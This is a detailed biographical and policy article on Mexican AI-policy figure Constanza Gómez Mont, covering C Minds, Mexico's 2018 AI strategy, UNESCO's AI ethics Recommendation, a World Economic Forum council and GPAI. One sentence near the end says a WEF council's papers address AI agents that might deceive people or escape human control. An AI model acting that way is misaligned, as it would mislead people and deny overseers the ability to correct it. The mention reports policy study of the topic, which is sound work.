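# Constanza Gómez Mont's career and international advisory roles in AI governance

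## Gómez Mont's career and the work in Mexico behind it

Constanza Gómez Mont is a Mexican social entrepreneur who works on public policy for artificial intelligence (AI) and on the use of new technologies in conservation. She founded C Minds, an organisation in Mexico that calls itself a women-led "action tank" on technology, society and the environment. She has also held advisory roles at UNESCO, the World Economic Forum, the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) and the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards.

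Much of the public information about those roles comes from short biographies that she or her organisation probably supplied. Her work in Mexico is better documented, because other participants, a member of the Mexican Congress and the OECD also wrote about it.

### From urban development to C Minds

The earliest dated profile of Gómez Mont accompanies *Making Mexico's government more legitimate* (2017), an article she wrote for the Centre for Public Impact, a non-profit that works with governments. The profile introduces her as a "social entrepreneur and urban development specialist" looking for new ways to solve social problems in cities, and does not mention AI. It describes C Minds as an "impact innovation agency" that she "co-founded" and that designed development strategies with the help of new technology and partners from different sectors. Most later biographies call her its founder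 rather than co-founder.

The founding date of C Minds is uncertain. The World AI Cannes Festival's *Constanza Gomez Mont*, a speaker biography for February 2024, says she had led initiatives through C Minds for 17 years, which would put its start at about 2007. But New America's *Constanza Gomez Mont*, a biography on the Washington think tank's site, gives 16 years as her whole time as a social entrepreneur, so the 17 years may well measure her career and not the organisation's age. DRCLAS's *C Minds*, an undated internship notice from Harvard's Latin American studies centre, gives the agency ten years' experience, a headquarters in San Francisco and an office in Mexico City. The name may also have changed, since Tecnológico de Monterrey's *Inteligencia artificial, lista para automatizar nuestro mundo*, a report of a policy meeting, lists "C Minds by PIDES" among the participants.

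"Action tank" is therefore a fairly late label for what began as an agency, a word that implies clients. In her World Economic Forum profile, *Constanza Gomez-Mont*, she lists consulting work for the IDB, the World Bank, the UN, embassies, and national and city governments. The New America biography adds Microsoft, Meta, Google and Huawei to the organisations she has advised or worked with as a partner. Such work is not unusual for a policy organisation without a large endowment, but it means that Gómez Mont, who gives independent advice on AI, has also had working relationships with companies that sell it and with at least one of the bodies she advises.

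By November 2017, the World Economic Forum had named her a Global Shaper, a member of its network of young community leaders. The British Council had named her a Climate Champion, and the British government had selected her for its International Leadership Programme. Her Forum profile also lists, without years, a win in the Impact Challenge of Singularity University, a Californian company that teaches courses on emerging technology, and a Paris Peace Forum award for one of the ten most promising initiatives. The only date for Singularity University comes from The Org's *Constanza Gomez Mont*, an aggregated career profile and weak evidence, which lists her as a participant in the "GSP 2016" programme. More recently, she received a 2023 award for North America from the network Women in AI, according to the Cannes biography, and a climate fellowship at Yale in 2024, according to ITIF's *Constanza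 Gómez Mont*, a biography from another Washington think tank.

The British connection is the only one with visible later work. Within a year of that 2017 profile, C Minds had co-written a British-funded report on Mexican AI policy. It is unknown whether the leadership programme had anything to do with the report.

### The white paper, the government's strategy and the coalition

The fullest account of Mexico's first AI policy is a policy brief by two people who made it, Gomez-Mont and Zapata (2020). Enrique Zapata was the federal government's Director General of Open Data when the policy was made, and later moved to CAF, the Latin American development bank that published the brief. The abstract describes the brief as the recollection of the initiative's leaders. Zapata and Gomez-Mont's *Mexico: the story and lessons behind Latin America's first AI strategy* is a shorter version.

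C Minds' part was a white paper, *Towards an AI Strategy in Mexico: Harnessing the AI Revolution*, which it produced with the British consultancy Oxford Insights. Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the Mexican and British governments commissioned it together, through Britain's Prosperity Fund. In an interview with Cristina Martínez Pinto, who then directed C Minds' AI lab, Malta Business Weekly named only the British Embassy as the commissioner. The number of experts also varies, from 68 interviewees in the Maltese article to "more than 80" in the later account. The recommendations fall into five areas, which the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Mexico AI Strategy*, a summary from George Washington University, sets out in some detail:

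- Governance, government and public services: an AI steering group, and an Office for AI to support the strategy across departments.
- Research and development: a national AI research centre, closer ties between universities and industry, and a "data sandbox" in which they could share data.
- Capacity, skills and education: AI training for civil servants, computational learning in schools, and more master's and doctoral programmes.
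- Data infrastructure: open government data, datasets that represent Mexico's population, and updated privacy law.
- Ethics and regulation: a review of competition law to take account of the value of data, and an AI ethics council to issue guidelines and quality marks.

The government's strategy was separate and much shorter. The Office of the President launched it in March 2018 with five actions: set up a governance framework around an AI subcommission, document how industry and government used AI, hold a public consultation on the white paper's medium- and long-term recommendations, promote Mexico in international forums, and work towards a national policy that could survive a change of administration. The interministerial commission on electronic government approved the subcommission on 30 April 2018, according to the chronology in federal deputy Loyola Vera's later AI bill, *Iniciativa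 con proyecto de decreto por el que se expide la Ley*.

In her Forum profile, Gómez Mont writes that the white paper "catalyzed" the strategy, which is a fair, if generous, description of C Minds' contribution. For that to be true, the paper must have come out before the strategy or at the same time. The Maltese article dates the paper to June 2018, three months after the strategy, but Loyola Vera dates it to March and quotes Zapata speaking of the launch of "this report" and the strategy together. The June date may belong to a later edition. The consultation on the paper's recommendations is stronger evidence for her claim, since the government could hardly consult the public on a document it had not used. The biography in illuminem's *Constanza Gomez Mont* goes further, crediting her with pioneering "the development of Mexico's National AI Strategy", which confuses the paper with the strategy.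 The George Washington University summary makes the same mistake by presenting the white paper as the national strategy. The paper also had several authors, and an OECD reference list credits it to "Martinho-Truswell, E. et al."

The third piece was IA2030Mx, a coalition of companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies that formed in 2018. Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the government launched it with partners and that it grew from ten institutions to more than 110. The OECD's *Mexican National AI Agenda* describes it as a "citizen coalition" with nine founding institutions. C Minds co-founded the coalition and chaired the six working groups that began drafting a national agenda at the end of 2019. The coalition published that agenda under its own name in 2020.

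By then the government had largely withdrawn from AI policy. Zapata and Gomez-Mont acknowledge that much official digital work halted after the 2018 election, and Loyola Vera notes that the new administration's 2021 plan for digital policy did not explicitly mention AI. The Wilson Center reported that Mexico fell from 22nd place in 2018 to 68th in a later edition of Oxford Insights' index of government readiness for AI. The coalition lasted longer, and the International Science Council (2025) still counted it among Mexico's ongoing initiatives.

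### What an advisory role is

Gómez Mont makes her case for taking part in international bodies in her article with Zapata. They contrast state direction in parts of Asia, a hands-off approach in North America and regulation in Europe, and argue that Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia have yet to choose. They argue that countries that do not lead will have to follow rules they had little or no say in. A seat on an expert group is one way to get a limited say. Gómez Mont and Zapata also want human rights and a wide distribution of benefits to be central to any AI strategy.

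A person in an advisory role gives advice or drafts text but does not vote on a government's behalf or make binding decisions. Few organisations have set out the terms of such roles as fully as the European Commission did for its AI group in its 2018 *Call for applications for the selection of members*. The group had up to 30 seats. Some were for organisations or people representing a shared interest, and others were for individuals "in a personal capacity", who had to declare conflicts of interest and act independently. The Commission covered members' travel costs but did not pay them, and it did not have to follow up on anything they produced.

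When the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a new scientific panel on AI in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said they would also serve in a personal capacity, for three years. A member serving in that capacity does not speak for her country. If a Mexican expert helps to draft a text, Mexico has not thereby agreed to it, and nobody in Latin America has chosen her as the region's representative. Anything she contributes from the region comes through her own knowledge and contacts.

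Individual contributions are also hard to see afterwards. The European group was to adopt its reports by consensus. If it had to vote, members on the losing side could have their reasons annexed to the text. A report could therefore show who disagreed, but not who had persuaded the others to add a paragraph. On its cover, UNESCO's *First draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which Gómez Mont says she worked on, names the drafting group but not its members. The group had already revised the text after a consultation that drew more than 50,000 comments. The cover also carries a warning that the draft does not necessarily represent the views of UNESCO's member states, who still had to negotiate it.

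### Biographies and the bodies' own records

Biographies on institutions' websites are often written by their subjects, though they look like the institutions' own statements. The Forum profile is in the first person ("I have worked during the last 15 years"), but most biographies are in the third person, which doesn't show who wrote them. The New America and Cannes biographies share whole phrases, including the claim that Gómez Mont "has led diverse high-level global processes", though one gives 16 years of experience and the other 17. They almost certainly come from one original, so together they count as one piece of evidence.

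An advisory body produces its membership lists, appointment notices, minutes and report credits for its own purposes, and has to answer for mistakes in them. Their weakness is that they show who held a seat but seldom what that person did in it.

Biographies are still useful, especially for establishing that Gómez Mont held a role, because a false claim to a named seat would be easy to expose and the host would have reason to object. They are less reliable in how they describe what she did in it. The Org's profile refers to her "membership" in a World Economic Forum council, New America's says she was invited "to Chair" it, and ITIF's describes her as a former chair.

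Accounts of her work for UNESCO also differ. According to the New America biography, she led several international processes, among them the "codevelopment" of UNESCO's agreement on AI ethics. According to the Forum profile, she was "part of the High Level Group to draft" it. The two could be consistent if "led" means that she had a prominent part in a collective effort, but most readers would take it to mean that she directed the work.

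UNESCO's documents make the second reading very hard to sustain. In April 2020, UNESCO (2020) announced that 24 independent experts, whom Director-General Audrey Azoulay had appointed in March, had begun the first draft. *Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem*, a short CV on the website of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, names Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, as the group's chairperson. This is another biography that its subject may have supplied, but it claims a specific office held by one person, and 23 colleagues could have contradicted it. Since someone else chaired the group of 24, "part of" is the description that fits, not "led".

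## UNESCO and the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

According to her biographies, Gómez Mont was part of the group that drafted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Her World Economic Forum profile and ITIF biography both list her as a member of the steering committee of Women4Ethical AI, a UNESCO platform of women experts that promotes gender equality in AI.

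Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for social and human sciences, confirmed in 2021 that Gómez Mont was one of the 24 experts who drafted the Recommendation. Ramos was moderating a session with her at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting, shortly after UNESCO's member states had approved the text. "Constanza was with us," Ramos told the audience, referring to the expert group. The source is the session's live captions, the Internet Governance Forum's *Ensuring diversity in the AI world* (2021), which carry a warning about transcription errors. In the captions, Ramos appears to introduce Gómez Mont as a voice of "the secret society", surely a mishearing of "civil society". The sentence about the expert group is clear enough, though, and Ramos's office supported the group's work.

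The Org's aggregated profile dates both roles to April 2020. That fits the drafting group, which first met from 20 to 24 April, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO to Develop Global Norms on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. But it can't be right for the Women4Ethical AI platform, which UNESCO launched in the week of 28 April 2023, according to its press release of that date, *Artificial Intelligence*. The platform began with 17 experts and two co-chairs, Ramos and Alessandra Sala of Shutterstock. GCED Clearinghouse's *Women4Ethical AI Conference* dates the launch to "CSW63", the 63rd session of the UN Commission on the Status of Women, held in March 2019. UNESCO had not yet commissioned the Recommendation then, so the number is probably a mistake for the 67th session, in March 2023. The Org may have filed two roles at one institution under the earlier date. Its profile also calls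 Gómez Mont a "Founding Member" of the steering committee, which is plausible, but the press release names only the co-chairs.

### Who held the pen

UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, commissioned the Recommendation in November 2019. On 11 March 2020, UNESCO (2020) announced the appointment of the Ad Hoc Expert Group, the 24 experts who would draft it. They came from all UNESCO regions for geographical balance, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). The Director-General appointed them, whereas governments nominate the experts of the Global Partnership on AI. Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI* reports that the appointments were for 24 months.

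UNESCO prepared a working document for the experts, *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), with a provisional outline and tables of possible principles and policy actions. Their task was to "collectively elaborate the first draft text". They worked online because of the pandemic and had a first version, dated 15 May, after about six weeks.

The public could then comment until 31 July. RedCLARA's *UNESCO invites to participate in consultation to contribute to the draft recommendation* passed the invitation on to readers of a Latin American research network. UNESCO counted more than 800 online responses, more than 500 participants in regional meetings and about 500 in workshops. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2020), a set of joint comments from other UN agencies, called the draft "a solid foundation" and suggested changes.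 The experts held their second meeting from 31 August to 4 September (UNESCO, 2020), and their revised draft is dated 7 September.

The text then passed to governments. Forty-eight member states and two observers sent comments, which UNESCO's secretariat incorporated in January and February 2021. The committee that negotiated the revised text also consisted of "experts", but member states had nominated them. Its first session, in late April, covered only a very small part of the text. Delegates then spent more than 40 hours over 12 days in informal consultations, going through over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs, before a second session in late June. The UNESCO rapporteur's outline of the process shows no drafting by the original 24 experts after September 2020. The General Conference adopted the text on 23 November 2021.

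Gómez Mont and her colleagues therefore wrote two drafts in 2020, but governments decided the final wording of every paragraph. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation, unanimously according to the agency's 2023 press release. Gómez Mont's World Economic Forum profile incorrectly describes it as "signed by 193 countries". It is not a treaty, so member states, including Mexico, did not sign or ratify it and took on no treaty obligations by adopting it. According to UNESCO's working document, the norms in such a text "are not subject to ratification". The agency invites states to apply them and to report on what they have done, generally every four years. The adopted version, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), asks states to apply it "on a voluntary basis", a phrase missing from the corresponding clause of the experts' September draft.

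### Three versions of the text

The experts' *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (UNESCO, 2020) differs from their September draft and from the adopted text on several matters important to Latin America.

| Matter | May 2020 | September 2020 | Adopted text, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low- and middle-income countries | Examples are "Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Central Asia", plus small island states | Examples are "least developed countries", "landlocked developing countries" and small island states | Same examples as in September |
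| Environment | Shares one policy action, "Impact on Culture and on the Environment" | Aims promise a "strong emphasis" on "protection of the environment and ecosystems" | Separate policy area, and "biodiversity" in the aims |
| Gender | Several passages, such as one on how to "empower women and girls", but no heading | "Gender equality" joins the main concerns in the preamble | Separate policy area |
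| Language | AI ethics courses "in local languages" | Concern for the "diversity and pluralism of languages" | AI ethics courses in "local languages, including indigenous languages" |

The preamble's mention of Latin America was removed while the experts, including Gómez Mont, were still drafting the text. Most of the region still comes under "low- and middle-income countries", but few of its states fit the new examples. Haiti is a least developed country, Bolivia and Paraguay are landlocked, and the Caribbean has many small islands, but Mexico fits none of these groups. The reason for the removal is unknown. It may only have been meant to tidy the list, since the May version left out South and Southeast Asia and the new categories are standard at the UN. The experts also added that poorer countries "have their own capacity", whereas the May draft had described them only as underrepresented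 in the debate. After the experts handed over the text, someone cut "ethical" from a warning about the neglect of "cultural and ethical pluralism".

The experts' September revision gave more weight to the environment and gender. When governments met in April 2021, the text already had eleven policy areas, as many as the adopted version, so the separate areas for environment, gender and culture probably predate the negotiations. The word "biodiversity" was added to the aims after Gómez Mont's group finished drafting, so it doesn't show her influence on the draft, even though she works on conservation.

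Governments mostly defended the passages on gender and language. Russia objected to the term "gender diversity" and proposed "gender equality" or a mention of boys and men, but the other delegations kept the original wording. They also kept the emphasis on women and girls, partly because gender is one of UNESCO's two global priorities. Delegates argued over whether teaching materials on AI ethics should be in local, indigenous or minority languages. They settled on "local languages, including indigenous languages", and Russia put on record its concern that this could exclude linguistic minorities.

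At the 2021 Internet Governance Forum, Gómez Mont said that only about 350 of some 6,000 languages are represented online, and mentioned projects in Mexico in which young people help indigenous groups translate their languages for different applications. She also argued for wider access to digital tools and more diversity among the people who build them. Her example was a group of Brazilian students whose virtual-reality video about a remote community without roads helped get roads built.

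These remarks, which she made after the text was finished, are the best evidence of her views, but they don't show that she wrote any particular passage. COMEST, UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology, had already raised gender equality, sustainability and cultural diversity in its 2019 study, before her group existed. UNESCO gave the experts that study as a starting point. The 24 experts then drafted the text together, revised it in response to tens of thousands of comments and handed it to governments, which amended it again.

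During the negotiations, Britain asked where a paragraph on human interconnectedness came from. UNESCO's rapporteur traced it to Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people, and cited three scholars. The idea was already in the May draft. The record identifies the tradition and some books, but not the expert who proposed them. No similar record is known for Gómez Mont, so there is no basis for crediting her with any of the Recommendation's wording or for ruling out that she contributed some of it.

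### The readiness assessment of Mexico

UNESCO developed a diagnostic tool, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, to help states apply the Recommendation. In June 2023, the National Alliance for Artificial Intelligence (ANIA), a network promoted by Senator Alejandra Lagunes, requested an assessment for Mexico. Centro-i, a Mexican think tank, carried it out under Elena Estavillo, a former telecommunications regulator. UNESCO's *Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024) presents the results.

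After an open call for participants, the organisers held 18 round tables on six themes. More than 250 people and organisations took part, including legislators, federal and state officials, academics, companies and civil society groups. Ramos, Lagunes and Estavillo presented the report in the Senate in July 2024, according to UNESCO (2024).

The assessors found that Mexico had no AI strategy in force six years after the 2018 strategy. In the 2023 Latin American AI index, the country scored 2.78 for vision and institutions, against a regional average of 33.68. Its law on access to information fared better, placing second of 138 countries in an international ranking, but the assessors added that open government had yet to become a reality.

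They recommended four things:

- Map the organisations and people who make up Mexico's AI ecosystem.
- Bring the legal framework for AI together.
- Design institutions to govern AI.
- Issue a national strategy that covers cybersecurity, ethics and inclusion, education and retraining, and infrastructure.

Much of this advice repeats the 2018 white paper by C Minds and Oxford Insights. Mexico had begun this work and then dropped it, and was now advised to restart it on a firmer basis.

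No known source records Gómez Mont taking part in the assessment. The acknowledgements list Lagunes and four members of the Centro-i team, but not her. She may have been among the 250 participants, though her biographies for the Forum, New America and ITIF do not mention it. C Minds is distantly connected to another UNESCO project. PIT Policy Lab, which UNESCO (2023) describes as "an independent C Minds spin-out", collaborated on a report on AI and indigenous peoples in Latin America and the Caribbean. Since the lab is independent, its work is not evidence that Gómez Mont contributed.

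Slides from a 2025 forum of Secihti, Mexico's science ministry, present the assessment as a roadmap for governing AI. In June 2026, delegates from more than 20 countries met in the Dominican Republic for Latin America's third AI ethics summit and agreed to set up a regional group of specialists in disinformation and AI, SciDev.Net reported in *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*.

### Women4Ethical AI since its launch

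Estavillo has also sat on the steering committee of Women4Ethical AI, according to GlobeWomen's *Elena Estavillo, CEO, Centro-I and Member, UNESCO Women4Ethical AI*. She, not Gómez Mont, is therefore a member of both that platform and the Mexican assessment.

When UNESCO launched the platform, it expected members to share research, contribute to a collection of good practices, and help governments and companies bring more women into the design of AI. Their main known publication is an outlook study on AI and gender, which UNESCO (2024) printed in advance for a conference in Paris on 30 October 2024. Gender STI's *Explore Resources and Materials on Gender Equality in STI* summarises the study as finding that most countries leave gender out of their AI policies or treat it only superficially. According to *UNESCO Women4Ethical AI Conference*, an account by the Munich research institute IEAI,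 the study ends with nine recommendations for putting the Recommendation's gender chapter into practice. The catalogue entry lists UNESCO as the author and credits Ramos with the prologue, but does not list individual members' contributions.

No later publication by the platform is known, and there is much less information about its work in 2025 and 2026. In June 2026 the IAU, an international association of universities, still described it as an active network that promotes women's participation in AI and gender-responsive policy and funding. Gómez Mont's role in those two years is unrecorded. ITIF's 2024 biography is the last dated source to list her on the steering committee, and it is unclear whether she is still a member.

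## The World Economic Forum council and the Global Partnership on AI

Several biographies say that Gómez Mont chaired one of the Global Future Councils of the World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation that holds the yearly meeting in Davos. The Forum chooses the councils' experts itself, and they can publish without any government's approval, whereas governments made the final decision on UNESCO's Recommendation. Governments nominate most of the experts in the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental partnership launched in June 2020, but do not control what they write.

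### How a Global Future Council works

A Global Future Council is a group of experts whom the World Economic Forum invites to study one subject for a fixed term. According to *The Network of Global Future Councils*, the Forum's concept note for the 2025-2026 round, each council has about 20 members, two co-chairs, and a Forum employee who manages its operations and deliverables. Members come from universities, companies, governments, civil society and international organisations. They meet regularly online, and once a year the whole network gathers for two days in the United Arab Emirates, where councils work on or finish their papers.

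The note promises members contact with other experts, a wide audience for their ideas and access to the Forum's other communities. It does not mention pay. It says the Forum's initiatives will build on the councils' insights, but it gives a council no power to commit the Forum, a company or a government to anything. A council's paper is therefore advice, and its influence depends on who chooses to use it.

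The network was larger in Gómez Mont's time than it is now. Nearly 1,000 experts took part in the round that began in autumn 2020, according to the World Economic Forum (2022). The next round, in 2023 and 2024, had around 600, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Future Councils*, and the present one has around 700. An ordinary seat in 2020 was therefore a fairly common distinction among people who work on technology policy, but a chair was much rarer because there were only about 40 councils.

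### Gómez Mont's title and term

Her council was the Global Future Council on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity. *CMU Researchers Named to World Economic Forum Global Future Councils* (Hayes, 2020), a Carnegie Mellon University notice, gives its term as October 2020 to September 2021 and names one member, Beatrice Dias, who worked on outreach at the university's CREATE Lab. The Forum must have extended or renewed the term, because a summary of the Forum's *Future Focus 2025*, the council network's joint report, says the councils sat until June 2022. The AI council published a paper in the last days of each term, one in September 2021 and the other in June 2022.

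The illuminem, Cannes, ITIF and New America biographies describe Gómez Mont as the council's chair, though New America's mistakenly calls the council a "Global Future Forum". The Org describes her as a member, which is consistent with the others because a chair is also a member. None of the five gives dates, and all of them may well rely on information from her or C Minds.

The World Economic Forum's profile of Gómez Mont does not mention the council. It does list her place on the steering committee of Women4Ethical AI, which UNESCO launched ten months after the council's round had ended, so the page isn't simply out of date. The omission of her chair role is odd on the Forum's own website, but the profile looks like a text that someone added to over the years, so an oversight is likelier than a false claim elsewhere.

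She probably chaired the council, since the claim to such a specific post has been public since at least February 2024. Her exact title may have been "co-chair" if councils had two leaders then, as they do now. If the council existed only in the 2020-2022 round, her term fell between October 2020 and June 2022. It is unconfirmed whether she led it for all of that time, and so for both papers.

### The fairness guide and the inclusion blueprint

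The council's first paper, the World Economic Forum's *A Holistic Guide to Approaching AI Fairness Education in Organizations* (2021), is about teaching employees to recognise and prevent unfair bias in AI systems. The council's 24 experts agreed on an approach that covers six functions within an organisation. For each one, the guide sets out the team's responsibilities, the knowledge its members need and the training they should get. It also recommends measures beyond education.

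Members of the council had published a shorter version of this kind of advice in VentureBeat (2021), a technology news site, three months earlier. They argued that the technology was moving faster than people's training, and that those who build and sell AI products often don't foresee the indirect effects of their work. One of their examples was a credit-scoring system that misses evidence of creditworthiness, so that some groups get lower limits or no loan at all. They proposed ten steps for companies, beginning with these two:

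- Appoint a chief AI ethics officer, who would run AI education with a board drawn from departments such as data science, communications and human resources. Staff could take concerns about fairness to this officer, who should ideally report to the chief executive.
- Draw up a template for an AI fairness charter, and have every department that uses AI complete it for its own work.

This advice is for large companies. A firm with thirty employees is unlikely to appoint a chief AI ethics officer and has few departments to draw a board from. The advice is also voluntary, so mostly companies already worried about bias would follow it.

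The second paper, the World Economic Forum's *A Blueprint for Equity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence*, has a wider scope. The council worked on it for ten months, according to a press release (World Economic Forum, 2022). Members met monthly, drew on anonymous interviews, and held a workshop with the Global AI Action Alliance, which the Forum had also set up. They wrote it for managers, technical teams, and decision-makers in government and business.

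The blueprint covers both the AI life cycle, which is the stages a system passes through from design to use, and the "ecosystem" of institutions and people around AI. It mainly recommends planning for equity and inclusion at both levels from the start, instead of correcting a finished product, because carefully tested software can still serve people badly if everyone who chose the problem, collected the data and judged the results had much the same background. It also proposes good practices for each stage.

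The blueprint's advice on hiring is more concrete. According to *Prioritise equitable hiring practices & career-building opportunities*, guidance from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, the blueprint recommends four "levers" for making AI teams more diverse. The first is to widen career paths by employing people from backgrounds unusual in AI, and to make this part of workforce planning. CSIRO's use of the blueprint also suggests that it had some readers outside the Forum.

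The Forum's summaries of the two papers mention no Latin American case and name no individual council members. The press release for the blueprint discusses only one community by name, the Māori of New Zealand. It quotes five people, including Susan Gonzales of AIandYou and Sara Stratton of Māori Lab, but not Gómez Mont. A chair would have been an obvious person to quote, so her absence is slight evidence that someone else was leading the council by then, although press officers choose whom to quote for many reasons.

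The release says that AI which excludes people has harmed linguistic minorities, among others. Gómez Mont had spoken at the Internet Governance Forum only months before about the lack of languages online. But many people who work on inclusion in AI share that concern, and another member could just as easily have raised it.

### How GPAI chose its experts

GPAI divided its experts among working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. According to the responsible AI group's first report, *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report*, most of its experts were designated by the partnership's 15 founding members or recommended by UNESCO, and were then to act "with full independence". At the end of November 2020 the group had 30 members in 17 countries. Three were in Latin America, two in Mexico and one in Argentina.

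An expert from Mexico usually needed her government's backing to join GPAI, while the Forum could invite her directly. GPAI's experts therefore had closer ties to their countries, though they did not speak for those countries. GPAI's reports carry a notice that they reflect the experts' personal opinions and not necessarily the views of their employers, GPAI or its member governments.

### The two environment reports

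GPAI's responsible AI group had a project called Responsible AI Strategy for the Environment (RAISE), which was the part of GPAI closest to Gómez Mont's interests. She had founded AI for Climate, an initiative on the same subject.

Clutton-Brock, Ament and colleagues wrote the project's report on nature conservation, *Biodiversity and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They were contractors from organisations such as the conservation charity WWF, the consultancy KPMG and Oxford University, and three GPAI experts supervised them. So the experts whom governments nominated to GPAI did not always write its reports.

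The report describes AI as a useful tool for conservation, for example to classify species, monitor changes in land use and track fishing vessels. It also warns that AI might add nothing to a project, serve as greenwashing, or help companies make a harmful business more efficient. AI might also weaken local communities' rights over their data, reach them in a language they don't use, or help someone persecute environmental activists. Existing data on species come mostly from the Global North and favour charismatic animals and habitats, which is a serious gap for a region as rich in species as Latin America.

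Clutton-Brock and colleagues recommended that governments set up laboratories around the world where AI specialists and biodiversity policymakers could work together. They also wanted governments to require open data on the supply chains that harm nature most. They observed that charitable foundations tend not to accept unsolicited applications, which favours people who already know the funders, and asked foundations to encourage applications from the Global South.

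The second report, GPAI's *Responsible AI Strategy for the Environment* (2023), records a four-hour online workshop on 4 August 2023. After talks by five invited speakers, the participants split into two groups to discuss international cooperation and practical projects. They wanted common standards for measuring environmental impact and more attention to indigenous knowledge, and they warned against "techno-colonialism", in which outsiders introduce technology without learning from local people. They did not settle how to reconcile a community's control over its data with the free flow of data that researchers want.

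Neither report lists Gómez Mont or C Minds in its credits or among the workshop's participants, and her biographies mention no role in GPAI. There is therefore no reason to count GPAI among her advisory positions.

Other Mexicans took part in the workshop. Its list of organisations includes the National Forestry Commission, the government of the state of Jalisco and Universidad Iberoamericana. C Minds, which has also worked in Jalisco, is not on the list. The material that participants shared included two studies of satellite images, one classifying land cover in Jalisco and the other mapping agave fields. One of the biodiversity report's five advisers was Christian Lemaitre of "UAM", probably the Universidad Autónoma Metropolitana in Mexico City, although a university in Madrid uses the same initials.

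### A Mexican co-lead on gender and inequality

Paola Ricaurte Quijano, a scholar at Tecnológico de Monterrey, had a more visible part in shaping a policy report on AI and inequality. *Robust regulatory frameworks needed to safeguard equity as AI systems proliferate*, a Future of Good news article, names her as the report's co-lead and gives her other affiliation, at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The report is almost certainly *Towards Substantive Equality in Artificial Intelligence*, which GPAI's responsible AI group published in November 2024.

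Ricaurte Quijano told the outlet that a "robust regulatory framework" was needed to prevent harm and make AI benefit everyone. According to the report, AI systems are not neutral, because they reproduce the values, language and knowledge of the places where people build them. They can therefore deepen inequalities of gender, race, ethnicity, ability, class and education. Earlier in the project, in 2023, the team reviewed research and existing initiatives and spoke with people from marginalised groups.

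The Forum's blueprint addressed much the same problem two years earlier, but its remedies were largely voluntary, whereas GPAI's report calls for regulation. GPAI published the report in Spanish as well as English and French. A companion text, GPAI's *Policy Guide for Implementing Transformative AI Policy Recommendations*, gives advice on putting the proposals into practice. Ricaurte Quijano's contribution is easier to establish than Gómez Mont's at the Forum. A news outlet named her as co-lead at the time and quoted her on the report's purpose, though the title of co-lead does not show which recommendations were hers.

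### GPAI and the Forum's councils since 2024

GPAI integrated with the OECD in mid-2024. The OECD's Working Group on Responsible AI now archives the group's reports. One of the last, from November 2024, is a study of public registers of government algorithms in Chile, the European Union and Britain. Chile is one of the few Latin American countries to serve as a case study in the group's work.

According to a notice on these late reports, the experts had planned them before the integration, and "consequently" GPAI and OECD members did not have to approve them. This implies that reports planned since then do need approval. If so, experts have lost some of the independence GPAI promised them in 2020, but governments would find it harder to disown a text they had approved.

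The Forum's interests have also changed. Its 2025-2026 list has no council on AI for Humanity, but it now includes one on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. Other councils deal with autonomous systems, information integrity, and jobs and new technologies. The World Economic Forum's *2025-2026 Term of Global Future Councils*, a set of preliminary descriptions, lists the data equity council under its earlier name, "Data Frontiers". Its proposed subject was synthetic data, which developers generate artificially to train AI when real data are scarce or private. The description still covered who benefits from AI, and included questions about how to share the gains fairly and avoid amplifying bias.

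The AGI council deals with larger dangers than the biased software of 2021. The World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence* lists five papers from October 2025 to July 2026. They cover global risks, cooperation between rival states, AI agents that might deceive people or escape human control, and how governments can prepare without knowing when AGI will arrive. The latest argues that AI's skill in cyberattack and defence may reveal its advances sooner than standard tests do.

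The council's co-chairs are Akiko Murakami, who heads Japan's AI Safety Institute, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. Its page does not list the other members, so it is unclear whether any come from Latin America. Their term ends in December 2026.

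## Regional and environmental roles

In her World Economic Forum profile, Gómez Mont writes of a "quest for making the ethical debate on AI more inclusive" and presents her roles at UNESCO and the IEEE as results of it. She doesn't define "inclusive" there, but most of the work she lists aims to give Latin America and other emerging economies a part in discussions that richer countries lead. In her later work on conservation, she wants to include people who live in and around forests and nature reserves.

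### Her public arguments

Gómez Mont makes her fullest recent argument for investing in nature in *Global Biodiversity Week in Colombia could move the dial on nature financing* (2025), a World Economic Forum article about an event in Cali. She writes that Latin America has 40% of the world's biodiversity and more than half of its primary forest, and that over half of the global economy depends on nature, yet less than 1% of financing reaches the communities that protect these ecosystems. She concludes that investing in nature is "smart, forward-looking capital allocation" rather than charity, and that people in biodiverse territories should "define the frameworks meant to protect them".

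The 1% figure is hard to judge because she does not specify what kind of financing she means. Her two conclusions can also conflict. She says investors hold back because of unpredictable returns, gaps in regulation and land disputes. Communities with real power over the terms might well turn down a project that investors like, and she does not discuss what should happen then. She also has a stake in the matter, since she directs NaturaTech LAC, an initiative that was a partner in the Cali event.

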